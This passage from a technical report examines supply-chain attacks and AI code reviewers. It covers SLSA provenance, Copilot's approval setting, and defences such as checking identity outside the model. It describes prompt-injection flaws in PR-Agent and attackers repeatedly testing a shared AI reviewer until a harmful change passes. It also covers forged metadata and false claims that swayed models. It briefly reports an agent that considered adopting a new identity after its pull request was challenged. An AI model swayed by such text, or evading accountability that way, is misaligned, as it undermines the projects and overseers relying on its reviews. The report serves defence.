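At least two later attacks also produced malicious packages with valid provenance. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool at the end of August, all validly attested. The CyberSec Guru attributes the valid attestations to the attacker's abuse of the project's own publishing workflow. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that in September the security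 company CloudSEK linked another such package to a campaign called GHAPPIER.

These cases show that TanStack was not a one-off, though they don't show what share of malicious packages have valid provenance. Trusted publishing removed the long-lived tokens that the first worm had stolen, and some attackers now target the workflows that replaced them. TanStack points out that the registry doesn't review individual releases under this system, so any code that runs in an approved workflow may be able to publish. As one remedy, it was considering a return to short-lived tokens with a manual review of each release.

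### Who has to review the source

Build provenance takes the source code as given. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, released in November 2025, added a source track that covers how code gets into a repository (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Source* defines the track's levels.

| Source level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its source in a version control system, such as Git |
| 2 | The hosting platform preserves the history and issues a tamper-resistant record of who made each change, when, and under which rules |
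| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on protected branches and provides evidence of this |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch |

SLSA (2025) explained in April of that year that its members had failed to agree on whether Level 4 should require a second reviewer and had postponed the decision.

An AI reviewer can't count as one of the two required trusted people, because the specification defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes". The person who submits a change may count as one of the two, so if a developer submits code that an AI model wrote, one other trusted person has to review it. If an AI agent submits the code from its own account, the agent doesn't count, so two trusted people have to review it.

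The specification also recognises trusted robots, which are automated systems that an organisation authorises to act in defined contexts. The organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from a rule, for example so that it can merge changes without two reviewers. The specification's examples are Dependabot and bots that copy code between repositories, but the definition does not exclude language models. An organisation could therefore refuse to count an AI reviewer's approval and still let that reviewer merge changes alone.

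Treating an AI reviewer as a trusted robot would fit the rule's wording better than its purpose. The rule requires that no one person can influence a trusted robot's identity or program. An AI reviewer could meet this requirement and still be easy to influence, because a contributor can change its verdict with a persuasive description without touching its program. Dependabot is much less open to this kind of influence because its task is narrow.

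Level 4 addresses some of the false approval claims that misled the agents in SEVRA-BENCH. An approval counts only for the final version of a change, so an attacker can't add code afterwards, and it doesn't carry over to another repository or branch. But the record can't show how carefully the two people read the change, and the specification recommends but does not require that reviews cover security. An organisation can also authorise the wrong person, as xz Utils did with Jia Tan. Because the project had two active maintainers, Lasse Collin would have been the only check on Jia Tan's changes.

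The specification has gaps too. Its format for reporting a project's source level lists values only up to Level 3, so a platform that followed it exactly couldn't report Level 4. It also requires every repository to have a stable identifier and gives a web address as an example. SlugFest happened because such an address stopped being stable when a project changed its name.

The source track also requires projects to prevent anyone from moving or deleting release tags, which might have protected users of tj-actions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* describes an attack on Trivy, a security scanner, in which the attacker replaced 76 release tags. The only tag that survived had been locked by GitHub's immutable releases feature.

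Some developers are applying the same tools to work done by AI agents. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration that used in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore to record how an agent produced software. A set number of people must approve the result, the agent can't merge its own work, and the approvals become part of the signed record. A later reviewer, human or AI, could check that record instead of trusting a claim in the description.

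### How many projects attest, and how many users check

PyPI's review of 2025 reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that about 17% of the year's uploads had an attestation. Because most uploads don't have one, a missing attestation on a Python package is a strong warning only when the package's earlier releases all had one, as with a missing signature on a commit.

At least 1,500 npm packages have set up trusted publishing, since all the exposed packages in SlugFest must have done so. The true number is probably far higher, because those 1,500 include only projects whose repository had changed its name.

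It is much harder to find out how often users verify attestations. npm users have to know about a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, and choose to run it. The check happens on their own machines, so public download counts don't show whether they ran it. According to SLSA, thorough verification takes a lot of resources, and few organisations can check every attestation for all the packages they depend on. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier do this once and publish a signed summary, which would save work but give users one more party to trust.

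### Whether the badge does more harm than good

npm marks packages that have provenance on their web pages. Critics argue that such a badge invites more trust than it earns, and TanStack is their best example. A user who compared a clean version with a malicious one would have seen the same publisher and the same repository, with valid provenance on both.

Defenders of provenance answer that it still limits what an attacker can do, even though it was never a claim of safety. If users require the expected provenance, someone who steals a maintainer's token can no longer publish a convincing release from their own laptop. Someone who registers a package with a confusingly similar name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. At TanStack, the attacker had to combine three separate weaknesses, which is a real obstacle, although the resulting worm could then spread automatically.

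The defenders also argue that provenance speeds up investigations. Here the statements directly identified the two failed runs, and TanStack had found how the attacker got in by about 21:30, roughly two hours after the first malicious upload. It is unclear how much of that speed came from provenance, because the maintainers could also search GitHub's records of their own jobs. Outsiders probably gained more, because provenance is public and Kurmi could identify the run without special access.

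Whether the badge helps overall depends on how people use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company faces 100 malicious releases among the packages it uses. In 60 cases the attacker has only a stolen token, and in 40 the attacker controls the project's real publishing workflow. The company inspects the contents of every new version and catches 80% of the malicious ones, so 20 get through.

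Now suppose the company also rejects every release that lacks the expected provenance. This blocks all 60 releases made with stolen tokens. If staff inspect the other 40 malicious releases as carefully as before, they catch 32 and miss 8. But if the badge makes staff less careful and they catch only half of the 40, then 20 get through, the same number as without the rule.

| | Inspection catches 80% | Inspection catches 50% of releases with the badge |
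|---|---|---|
| No provenance rule | 20 get through | – |
| Provenance rule, 40 attackers control the workflow | 8 get through | 20 get through |
| Provenance rule, all 100 attackers control the workflow | 20 get through | 50 get through |

The last row shows what would happen if every attacker learned to take over workflows. The rule would block nothing, and a company that had relaxed its inspections would be worse off than one that had never used provenance. Some attackers would presumably fail or give up, so the real outcome should be better. The critics and the defenders are both partly right. A company can have good reason to reject a release because it lacks provenance, but it would be unwise to stop inspecting releases just because their provenance is valid.

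## When an AI reviewer's approval counts towards a merge

SLSA's highest source level counts only human approvals. On GitHub, however, the AI assistant Copilot can now submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires for a merge, if administrators allow it. GitHub announced the change on 1 September 2026 in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Copilot could already comment on pull requests.

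The setting is off by default. A company's administrators can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation. An organisation can turn it on for all or some of its repositories, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot to approving certain file paths. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't affect merging.

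The feature was still in public preview in late October, and GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's review with a human one. A team at the UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot does not replace human code review or security review.

According to GitHub, Copilot also skips some files, including dependency files such as `package.json`, where one new line can bring in a package of someone else's code. GitHub doesn't say whether Copilot can approve a pull request that contains a file it skipped. Administrators can avoid the question by excluding such files from the paths Copilot may approve.

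### How GitHub counts approvals

Suppose Ana's project requires one approval before anyone can merge into its main branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* and *Available rules for rulesets* describe what happens next:

1. A reviewer approves the change, comments on it or requests changes. Copilot only comments unless an administrator has turned approvals on.
2. GitHub counts the approvals from accounts with write access. With the new setting on, it counts Copilot's approval like a teammate's.
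3. GitHub looks for objections. A request for changes can block the merge until the reviewer approves or someone with write access dismisses the request.
4. GitHub applies any rules for particular files. A project can require approval from a file's designated owner, or from up to 15 named teams.
5. GitHub looks at the required status checks, which are mostly test results. A skipped check counts as a pass. Anyone with write access can report a result, unless the project has specified which app it must come from.
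6. Someone merges the change, or GitHub merges it automatically if the project has chosen that option.

In a project that requires one approval and merges automatically, Copilot's approval can therefore be the last condition met, and nobody has to read Ana's change. The only rule GitHub mentions for Copilot's approvals is the general one, so a rule that requires approval from a specific team should still bring in a person. Administrators can sometimes skip these requirements. Branch protection rules exempt them by default, while rulesets, GitHub's alternative system, exempt only those the project has allowed to bypass the rules.

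According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can't supply the required approval, so another reviewer has to. In August 2026, GitHub extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026), but it doesn't say whether Copilot's approval counts on those pull requests. If it does, Copilot's approval of its own code could satisfy a rule meant to bring in a second person.

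### When a new commit follows an approval

If a contributor pushes another commit after a reviewer approves, the reviewer hasn't seen the final code. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could use this gap to add dangerous code just before the merge.

GitHub has two optional settings that guard against changes made after approval. The first records the diff at the moment of approval and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes. The second keeps earlier approvals, but someone other than the person who pushed last must approve the latest version. GitHub recommends the first to projects worried about attackers adding code to approved pull requests.

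According to GitHub, a new commit dismisses Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". But a new commit dismisses a human's approval only if the project has turned on the first setting, so it is unclear whether Copilot's approval lapses in every project or only in those. Turning the setting on ensures that it lapses. Copilot won't review the new version until someone asks, unless the project has chosen automatic reviews of every push.

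Until June 2023, GitHub could add together approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit. It also accepted merges that a developer had prepared by hand, even if they contained unreviewed changes. GitHub then closed both gaps for protected branches (GitHub, 2023). The approvals had always been authenticated, but GitHub sometimes applied them to something the reviewer hadn't approved.

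It is easier to ask Copilot to review the same code repeatedly than to ask a human, who would probably want to know why. An unfavourable Copilot review is only a comment, so it doesn't block the merge or prevent a later approval. Alexopoulos and colleagues found four harmful changes that Claude Code or CodeRabbit passed in 18 of 40 repeat reviews (45%). If Copilot passed such a change at the same rate and each review were independent, three requests would have an 83% chance of producing at least one approval (1 − 0.55³).

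### Practising on the reviewer

An attacker can often practise privately on an AI reviewer, which isn't possible with a human maintainer. Projects such as strapi publish their reviewer's configuration, so an outsider can run the same set-up on a private copy of the project. Outsiders can't copy the models behind Copilot, but they can pay for Copilot to review a private copy of a public project, which includes the project's instruction files. GitHub estimates that a review at the default effort level uses $0.25 to $5 of AI credits, so 100 practice reviews would cost $25 to $500 plus machine time.

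The reviewer's explanations also help attackers. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that attackers who used these explanations to revise the code succeeded more often than those who revised only the surrounding text.

Attackers gain the most from practicing against a reviewer when many projects use the same one. Suppose 100 projects each have a human reviewer who catches 95% of harmful changes, and each reviewer misses different ones. An attacker who sends one harmful change to all of them can expect five projects to accept it and 95 to reject it, and the rejections will probably raise an alarm. Now suppose all 100 projects use one AI reviewer that also catches 95%, and its verdict depends only on the code. The attacker can test harmful changes in private until one passes, which should take about 20 attempts, and then send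 only that change, which all 100 projects will accept.

Real AI reviewers are less uniform, because their verdicts vary between runs and each project adds its own instructions. But GitHub doesn't let customers choose Copilot's model, saying that switching would probably make reviews less reliable.

Adding a second model raised the share of critical bugs caught on a benchmark called ReviewBench only from 61.3% to 66.2%, according to a GitHub text reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*. If the second model also caught 61.3% and its misses were independent of the first's, the pair would catch 1 − 0.387² = 85%. The models probably miss many of the same bugs, although GitHub also discards findings it judges to be false, which may explain some of the shortfall.

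A shared reviewer helps defenders in one way, because its developer can fix a weakness once for everyone. Anthropic did this when it closed the hole in Claude Code's GitHub component. This approach works only if the developer responds and the projects using the reviewer update.

### What outsiders could do through PR-Agent

PR-Agent is an open-source review tool whose prompt includes a pull request's title and description. Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security reported two flaws in it to its developer, CodiumAI, in July 2024. *Careful Where You Code* (Amiet, 2024) describes what an outsider could do with them.

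The first flaw was a prompt injection that let someone with no role in a project control what PR-Agent posted. Comments on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub, can contain commands, and GitLab ran the commands in PR-Agent's comments with PR-Agent's permissions. If those permissions were broad enough, an outsider could close another person's pull request, change its target branch, or approve it, but could not merge it.

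Such an approval would look real to anyone checking the record, because GitLab would correctly attribute it to PR-Agent's account. A login protects against someone else using the reviewer's account, but not against someone who controls what the reviewer writes.

The second flaw exposed the keys PR-Agent used to access GitHub, GitLab and its language model. PR-Agent's installation guide recommended giving it permission to change the repository's contents, so a leaked key could let a stranger rewrite the project. In a simplified copy of one real project's set-up, Amiet altered the code and obtained the credentials for publishing the software. Human maintainers also lose credentials, as in the tj-actions attack, but a stranger's comment on a pull request is not normally the cause.

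More than 150 projects used PR-Agent through GitHub's automated jobs alone, and any of these projects might have been vulnerable because the flaws were in the tool. Amiet contacted CodiumAI several times, got no reply, and published on 29 August 2024. An unrelated update had stopped the demonstration from working, but by November it worked again on the latest version. Amiet suggested a list of settings that comments could never change, and narrower permissions to limit what an attacker could do with a leaked key.

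In July 2026, GitHub put Copilot's code reviewer behind a firewall that restricts its network access. The firewall doesn't work on machines that customers run themselves, where reviews continue without it (GitHub, 2026).

### Instructions from the contributor's branch

The same July update gave contributors more control over the instructions Copilot receives. Projects can keep these instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, for example to list the checks Copilot should apply. Copilot used to read them from the branch that would receive the change, which normally only people with write access can alter. It now reads them from the contributor's branch so that developers can test new instructions before merging them.

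This is convenient for a team revising its own guidelines, but it also lets a pull request change the rules for its own review. A human reviewer would notice if an author submitted new review rules along with the code. GitHub doesn't mention an exception for pull requests from outsiders. A project that lets Copilot approve changes could exclude the instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve, which should at least send any pull request that edits them to a person.

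Copilot also takes in other text from outsiders. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it reads linked issues and pull requests to check whether a change meets the project's requirements. It is also more likely to consult a connected system, such as an issue tracker, if the description mentions a reference number from that system. But it can't see replies to its review comments, so a contributor can't argue with it in those replies as Mythos 5 argued with Demir.

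### Datadog's detector and Cloudflare's reviewer

Datadog, whose reviewer flagged a commit from the tj-actions campaign, avoids much of this risk by not letting the reviewer approve anything. The reviewer checks pull requests after they are merged into the main branch and alerts security engineers if one looks malicious. If an attacker gets it to classify a malicious change as harmless, the attacker is no better off than if the reviewer didn't exist.

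The first version of Lamb and colleagues' system wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. To make the alerts useful, they spent six months adding examples and listing known false alarms in the instructions. Colleagues also attacked the system with prompt injections and deception. The system splits long diffs into pieces, judges each separately and keeps the most severe verdict, so an attacker can't hide one bad file among thousands of harmless ones simply by making the change too long for the model.

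The reported accuracy of over 99.3% is the share of all verdicts that were right. Most pull requests in the test set were harmless, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the system catches malicious ones. Its balanced accuracy suggests that it missed about 13% of them. If so, an overall error rate of 0.7% means that about 5% of the set was malicious (0.7 ÷ 13), and a program that called every change harmless would have scored about 95%.

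The set had hundreds of pull requests, so the detection rate may be based on a few dozen attacks at most. The system also detected every malicious commit linked to known npm compromises in Datadog's collection, which is encouraging, although these attacks were also already public.

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, gives its AI reviewer more power. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) presents the reviewer as a remedy for the delays human review causes. The reviewer checks each change against the company's engineering rules, among other things. If a change breaks a rule the company has begun to enforce, Cloudflare has the reviewer withhold its approval or block the merge.

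In the first 30 days, the system made 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes in 5,169 repositories, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary (2026). That is about 2.7 reviews per change. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98.

Developers can override the reviewer by leaving a comment, and sysdesign-wiki also reports that they did so on 288 changes, or 0.6%. This low rate suggests that the reviewer seldom obstructed developers. It doesn't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed, because nobody needs to override a mistaken approval. Cloudflare's reviewer also works mainly on the company's own code, where strangers have less opportunity to submit changes than in a public project.

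### How many reviews AI does

By GitHub's own count, Copilot passed 60 million code reviews in March 2026. *GitHub Copilot Code Review Hits 60M Reviews* (Jengar, 2026) reports that usage had grown tenfold since April 2025 and that Copilot handled more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. All AI reviewers together must have a larger share. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* includes rankings in which CodeRabbit has posted more reviews than Copilot since mid-2025.

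"One in five reviews" and the industry estimate of one in seven pull requests in late 2025 have different units, so comparing them does not show a trend. A pull request can have several reviews, as at Cloudflare, and an AI reviewer that comments after every push adds to the review count each time.

Default settings also affect the totals. From 20 July 2026, anyone who turned on GitHub's Code Quality product also got automatic Copilot reviews on every pull request to the main branch. GitHub reversed this on 7 August after users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice (GitHub, 2026).

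None of these figures shows how often an AI's approval replaced a person's. Since April 2026, organisations have been able to count their merged pull requests that Copilot reviewed, using a measure described in GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026). But the measure doesn't separate changes that a person also reviewed from those that only Copilot reviewed.

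### How many changes people don't review

Counts of unreviewed changes vary widely. CodePulse, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, used public GitHub records from 262,212 repositories for its *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%*. It counted a change as unreviewed if it had no approvals, requests for changes or review comments. By that definition, 90% of merged changes over 1,000 lines were unreviewed in 2025, up from 83% in 2024.

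Authors often merge their own work after a colleague has approved it, so Ash is wrong to infer from the 71% self-merge rate in *What I learned analyzing 800K GitHub pull requests* that 71% of code had no second reader. The sample also contains more repositories than developers (191,099) and only about three pull requests per repository, so many of the repositories must be personal projects with nobody available to review.

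Graphite's *13% of PRs are merged without review* covers only active committers since 2023. Graphite, which sells review tools, found that the median developer merged 0.6% of their pull requests without review. A group of frequent committers, 15% of developers, accounted for 83% of the unreviewed merges. These figures are probably a better guide to professional teams, while CodePulse's are closer to describing GitHub as a whole.

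A recorded review may have been quick. Graphite estimates that people approved 65% of merged pull requests with minimal comments. In 8.4% of cases, several reviewers approved and none left a comment. A short, correct fix may need no comment, so these reviewers weren't necessarily careless, but their approval doesn't show that anyone looked for a security flaw.

### Replacing a careful or a careless review

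An AI approval can make review better or worse, depending on what it replaces. Suppose a human reviewer catches 60% of harmful changes, an AI reviewer catches 80%, and their misses are independent. The table shows how many of 100 harmful changes would get through with these invented numbers.

| Approvals required | AI reviews normally | Attacker persuades the AI every time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
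| One person | 40 | 40 |
| Two people | 16 | 16 |
| One person and the AI | 8 | 40 |
| The AI alone | 20 | 100 |

In this example, adding the AI to an existing human reviewer can only help, as long as the person still reads as carefully. Adding it to a project with no reviewer can't make things worse either. The risk comes from replacing a person with the AI. Replacing one of two human reviewers halves the number of harmful changes that get through in normal conditions, but lets through two and a half times as many if attackers can persuade the AI.

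If the AI replaces the only human reviewer, the number that gets through depends on the share *q* of harmful changes whose authors persuade it:

harmful changes that get through = 20 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q* = 20 + 80*q*

This is lower than the human reviewer's 40 when *q* is below 25%. If the human approves most changes without reading them and catches only 10%, the AI is the better reviewer until *q* reaches 87.5%.

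For honest mistakes, *q* should be low, because the people who make them aren't trying to deceive anyone, and an AI could well do better than a hurried colleague. But when Alexopoulos and colleagues adapted their text to the reviewer, as a determined attacker would, the tools accepted 32 of 33 harmful changes (97%), which is above both thresholds.

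## What an AI reviewer should verify

An attacker who adapts a pull request's text to an AI reviewer can usually persuade it. A project therefore needs checks that don't depend on how convincing the pull request sounds. For each of the main attacks and experiments, the table lists the signal that people or software relied on and a check that caught the problem or probably would have.

| Case | Signal trusted | Authenticated? | What went wrong | Check |
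|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The company's signature | Yes | Up to 18,000 customers installed a backdoor | Rebuilding independently from the source |
| PHP, 2021 | Names of the founder and a maintainer | No, but the intruder had their passwords | Two commits added a backdoor | Reading the diff |
| False Dependabot commits, 2023 | The bot's name | No | Attackers stole secrets and passwords | Comparing the change with the bot's usual work |
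| xz Utils, 2024 | Jia Tan's record and signature | Yes | Two releases contained a backdoor | Comparing the release archive with the repository |
| tj-actions, 2025 | Version tags | No | Automated jobs leaked keys | Pinning the component to an exact commit |
| Manifold's test, 2026 (SC Media) | Author name | No | Claude approved harmful code | Looking up the account, and judging the code regardless |
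| Claude Code's GitHub component, 2026 | "[bot]" at the end of an account name | Yes | Outsiders could trigger a powerful job | Checking every account's permissions |
| TanStack, 2026 | Build provenance | Yes | 84 malicious package versions | Comparing each package with the last clean version |
| Mythos 5, 2026 (AISI) | A second account's endorsement | Only the login | A reader doubted his correct warning | Running the code in isolation |
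| Shahriar and colleagues | Forged metadata | No | Models dropped up to 97% of their detections | Judging the code without metadata |
| Melo and colleagues | Claimed earlier approval | No | Five of eight agents became much more lenient | Looking up the approval |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Description, commit message and comments | No | Two tools accepted 32 of 33 harmful changes | Removing the text |
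| *Trusting the Tool* | False analyser notes | No | Detection fell by up to 19 points | Testing each note separately |
| Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Code comments | No | Detectors cleared over 90% of the flaws they had found | Filtering out unconfirmed comments |

In four of the nine real-world cases, the signal was authenticated. Better identity checks would have fixed the "[bot]" flaw but would not have helped with SolarWinds, xz Utils or TanStack, where harmful software carried genuine signatures.

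Existing guidance mostly concerns who approves a change and when. SLSA counts only human approvals towards its highest source level, and the Open Source Security Foundation recommends a new approval when the code changes. Four further rules would govern how an AI reviewer treats names and claims:

- Ordinary software checks identity and gives the model only the verified result.
- A verified identity may add scrutiny or decide permissions, but it does not excuse unsafe code.
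- The reviewer extracts and tests each claim, and gives no weight to a claim it can't test.
- The reviewer judges the code without the metadata, then again with it.

### Checking identity outside the model

A short program can look up on GitHub which account opened a pull request, whether that account has write access to the project, and whether each commit has a valid signature. It then gives the model fixed fields, such as "write access: no", and leaves out the author name typed into the commit. A persuasive description can't change these results, and developers can test the program on known cases.

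The program that checks identity should run in a separate job from the model, so that the model's machine doesn't need the token the check uses. Microsoft points out that the machine running an automated GitHub job may hold cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. An AI reviewer running there also reads text from outsiders.

Ordinary software can also make mistakes when checking identity, as GMO Flatt Security showed with Claude Code's GitHub component. But the component's developers could fix that mistake in one place and add a test to keep it from returning. A model's tendency to trust famous names is much harder to find and remove.

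Hiding the author's name can also remove a useful clue, such as a bot's name on a change that the bot would never make. The program can preserve such clues by reporting the mismatch, for example that the author field names Dependabot but another account pushed the commit. It shouldn't reject the commit for that reason alone, because legitimate commits often have mismatches.

### What a verified identity may decide

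Identity should determine who may merge, publish a release or edit a workflow file, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a deleted check was necessary. Removing a necessary check leaves the same flaw in the code whoever removes it.

A project can use identity to decide which changes people read most closely and still have the AI read every change in full. The main argument for reading experienced maintainers' work less closely is that attention is scarce, and reviewers could save time this way if those maintainers make fewer mistakes. In the earlier calculation with authenticated names, relaxing review for maintainers let through only three more malicious changes in a million requests. That could be worth the time saved for human reviewers, but relaxing an AI's review saves little, since Cloudflare's median review cost $0.98.

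Extra scrutiny of a new author's code should come from the review process, such as a second human reviewer or more tests, rather than from telling the model that the author is new. In Shahriar's study, models given such descriptions often produced more warnings without getting better at telling good code from bad.

A verified account can also be stolen, as happened at PHP. The thief then passes the identity check, but the code still gets a full review. For sensitive files, a project can require approval from a second person, so that one stolen account isn't enough to get a change merged.

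Blocking an account after an attack is useful but limited, because the attacker can open another. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which AISI reports that an agent considered adopting a new identity after people challenged its pull request.

### Testing claims one at a time

Melo and colleagues recommend that the reviewer first list what the pull request claims and then, as a separate step, check each claim against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the project's history or independent outside evidence.

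An AI reviewer should verify that the record matches what the claim means. *VeeReview* audited 147 references to automated test results and found that 56 appeared alongside a passing status, but it did not establish whether the statements reported that status correctly. A tool that only checks whether a test result exists would miss a false description of it.

*Trusting the Tool* has the best figures on how well a model can test claims. The table gives the paper's full results for DeepSeek's chat model when it verified each assurance separately.

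| Statement that a check is present | Confirmed | Refuted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| False | 10% | 76% | 14% |

A reviewer that relied only on confirmed claims would keep 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. That is much better than believing every claim, but an attacker can make several. If errors are independent, the chance of confirming at least one of five false claims is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The reviewer should therefore treat a confirmed claim as settling only the point it addresses, not as grounds to approve the whole change.

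These statements were also easier to test than many in a pull request, because the model had all the code it needed. It couldn't have tested a claim about last week's meeting. A reviewer can give such a claim no weight without counting it against the contributor, who may be telling the truth and can often add a link to a record.

Discarding every reassuring statement without testing it can reduce a reviewer's detection rate. When the researchers removed all the analyser's assurances, including the true ones, DeepSeek's detection rate with otherwise accurate notes fell by ten points.

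How the reviewer handles a refuted claim also affects its accuracy. In development tests, DeepSeek's accuracy on vulnerable functions with false assurances rose from 59% to 72% when a separate step checked the claims and showed the refuted ones as contradicted by the code. It rose by only six points when the refuted claims were silently removed. The final test on new functions confirmed the gain from showing the refutations only for DeepSeek, which lost no accuracy when the notes were true.

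An AI reviewer that checks a list of claims should still look for flaws that nobody mentioned. In a small preliminary experiment with 30 pairs of functions, DeepSeek judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs when it received no notes, but in only five or six when it received the analyser's findings as a checklist. After completing the checklist, it called more functions safe.

### Reading the code before the metadata

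A reviewer that starts with the code alone can form a view before anyone tries to influence it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two ways to do this on their four detectors. In the first, they used a single prompt to tell the detector to analyse the code first and revise its verdict only if it found a real mistake. In the second, they used a separate call to analyse the code with all comments removed, then gave the detector that analysis along with the commented code. The table shows the share of detected flaws that the attacker's comments still hid after up to five revisions.

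| Detector | No defence | Code first, same prompt | Code first, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 91.2% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| OpenVul | 97.4% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| Vul-RAG | 95.5% | 48.6% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |

The separate call stopped every attack on VulnLLM-R but almost none on VulTrial. VulTrial's copies of GPT-4o debate the first verdict and can overturn it. Vul-RAG searches again for similar vulnerabilities after the comments return, and the results can also override the first analysis.

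In the second reading, the reviewer should keep any flaw it found in the code-only reading until it finds evidence that resolves it, either in the code or in a record that the contributor couldn't write. The metadata could still cause extra alarms, but it couldn't remove a correct finding unless the check of that evidence also went wrong.

This arrangement also addresses the objection that context prevents false alarms. If a contributor explains that a deleted check was redundant, the reviewer can look for the other check on the second reading and withdraw the warning if it finds one. On the first reading, the reviewer can still use the project's merged history, which an outsider can't rewrite and which may contain warnings about earlier flaws.

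*MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built from pull requests to a library of computer-checked mathematics, presents evidence in a similar order. The model first receives the diff and nearby code, then the results of automated checks, and finally the title and description. The benchmark is designed to measure whether each addition helps the model judge if a change is ready to merge. It is not designed to test whether the model can resist deception.

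*Trusting the Tool* suggests that the order alone may not help much. DeepSeek first judged the code without the analyser's notes, then reconsidered with them. Its accuracy when the notes gave false assurances rose by about five points, much less than when the claims were tested separately. However, this was the only arrangement that significantly improved the model's use of true notes, also by about five points. Combining it with claim-checking raised accuracy with false assurances by six points, less than claim-checking alone. Those results come from the development set, and none of these studies tested all four rules together.

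At Cloudflare's median price, a project with 10,000 pull requests a week would pay about $9,800 more each week for a second reading. It could save much of that by skipping the second reading when the first finds nothing and the remaining questions don't depend on the description.

### Google's trial of anonymous authors

People can also review code without seeing who wrote it. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment at Google in early 2019. The researchers built a browser extension that removed authors' names from Google's review tool and related emails. Of the 1,650 engineers they invited, 439 volunteered. They randomly assigned 330 to review without names and 109 to review as usual. In the anonymous group, 300 engineers reported on 5,217 reviews.

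After approving a change, these engineers said whether they knew who had written it and, if so, named the author. The results depended on the kind of review. Most changes came from someone on the reviewer's own team, but "readability" reviews, which check style and good practice in a programming language, went to randomly chosen engineers with the right certification.

| | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
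|---|---|---|
| Guessed correctly | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Unsure | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Guessed wrongly | 2.1% | 0.4% |

Reviewers most often recognised the author from the part of the code or the nature of the change. They also knew because the author had contacted them. An AI reviewer doesn't talk with the team, but it could guess the author by searching the project's history for the person who usually edits the file. A wrong guess can help an attacker. At PHP, it would have pointed to Nikita Popov, who had just been working on the lines the attacker changed.

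Anonymity had little measurable downside. Reviewing time rose in both groups, from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes without names and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes with them. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. They also found no significant change in how often engineers later reversed code they had reviewed anonymously. Reversals are a crude measure of quality, though, since a security flaw can remain unnoticed for years.

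When asked about the main benefit, 65 of 198 respondents said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise. One admitted being more willing to approve a trusted colleague's change "even if I don't fully understand the content". The main drawback, according to 111 of 233 respondents, was missing context, such as the reason for a change or how urgent it was.

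Reviewers could press a button to reveal the author but did so in only 47 of 5,159 logged reviews. Some had a good reason. In one case, an author had added themselves to a file's list of owners, but the extension hid the new owner's name, so the reviewer couldn't tell who was gaining control of the file. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping such a button and revealing the author after approval. For an AI reviewer, the identity program could handle most cases where there is a good reason to reveal the author by reporting whether the account has permission to make the change.

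The researchers did not test whether anonymity reduced bias, which they thought would need a larger study. *Experiences Implementing and Deploying Anonymous Code Review* (Dicker, Murphy-Hill and Sarma, 2024) later described putting the practice into use.

### The burden on newcomers

In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that the pushback code authors got from reviewers varied with these characteristics. They estimated that this took up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at Google. Extra scrutiny for unfamiliar accounts could add to this unfairness and drive away newcomers whom volunteer projects need.

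A project can reduce the burden by basing most extra checks on what a change touches. A spelling fix in the documentation then gets a quick review and an edit to the login code gets a slow one, whether the author is a newcomer or a maintainer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest starting anonymous review with newcomers' pull requests, where the risk is low because the reviewer usually knows little about the author anyway.

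Some inequality would remain. Newcomers can't merge their own work, and a maintainer may have to approve their automated tests. Ignoring untestable claims also hurts newcomers more than maintainers, since a maintainer who says "we agreed on this last week" can usually ask a colleague to confirm it on the record.

### One pull request, step by step

Suppose a web application lets customers download reports. Before opening a file, it checks that the requested name doesn't lead outside the reports folder. A pull request deletes that check. The author field names Mara Lind, a project maintainer. According to the description, the security team has approved the change, the program that receives each request performs the same check, and all tests pass.

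| Step | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check identity | Ordinary software looks up the account, its permissions and the signature | The account isn't Lind's and has no write access. The commit is unsigned |
| 2. Apply permissions | The project's rules require approval from the owner of the download code | GitHub blocks the merge until the owner approves |
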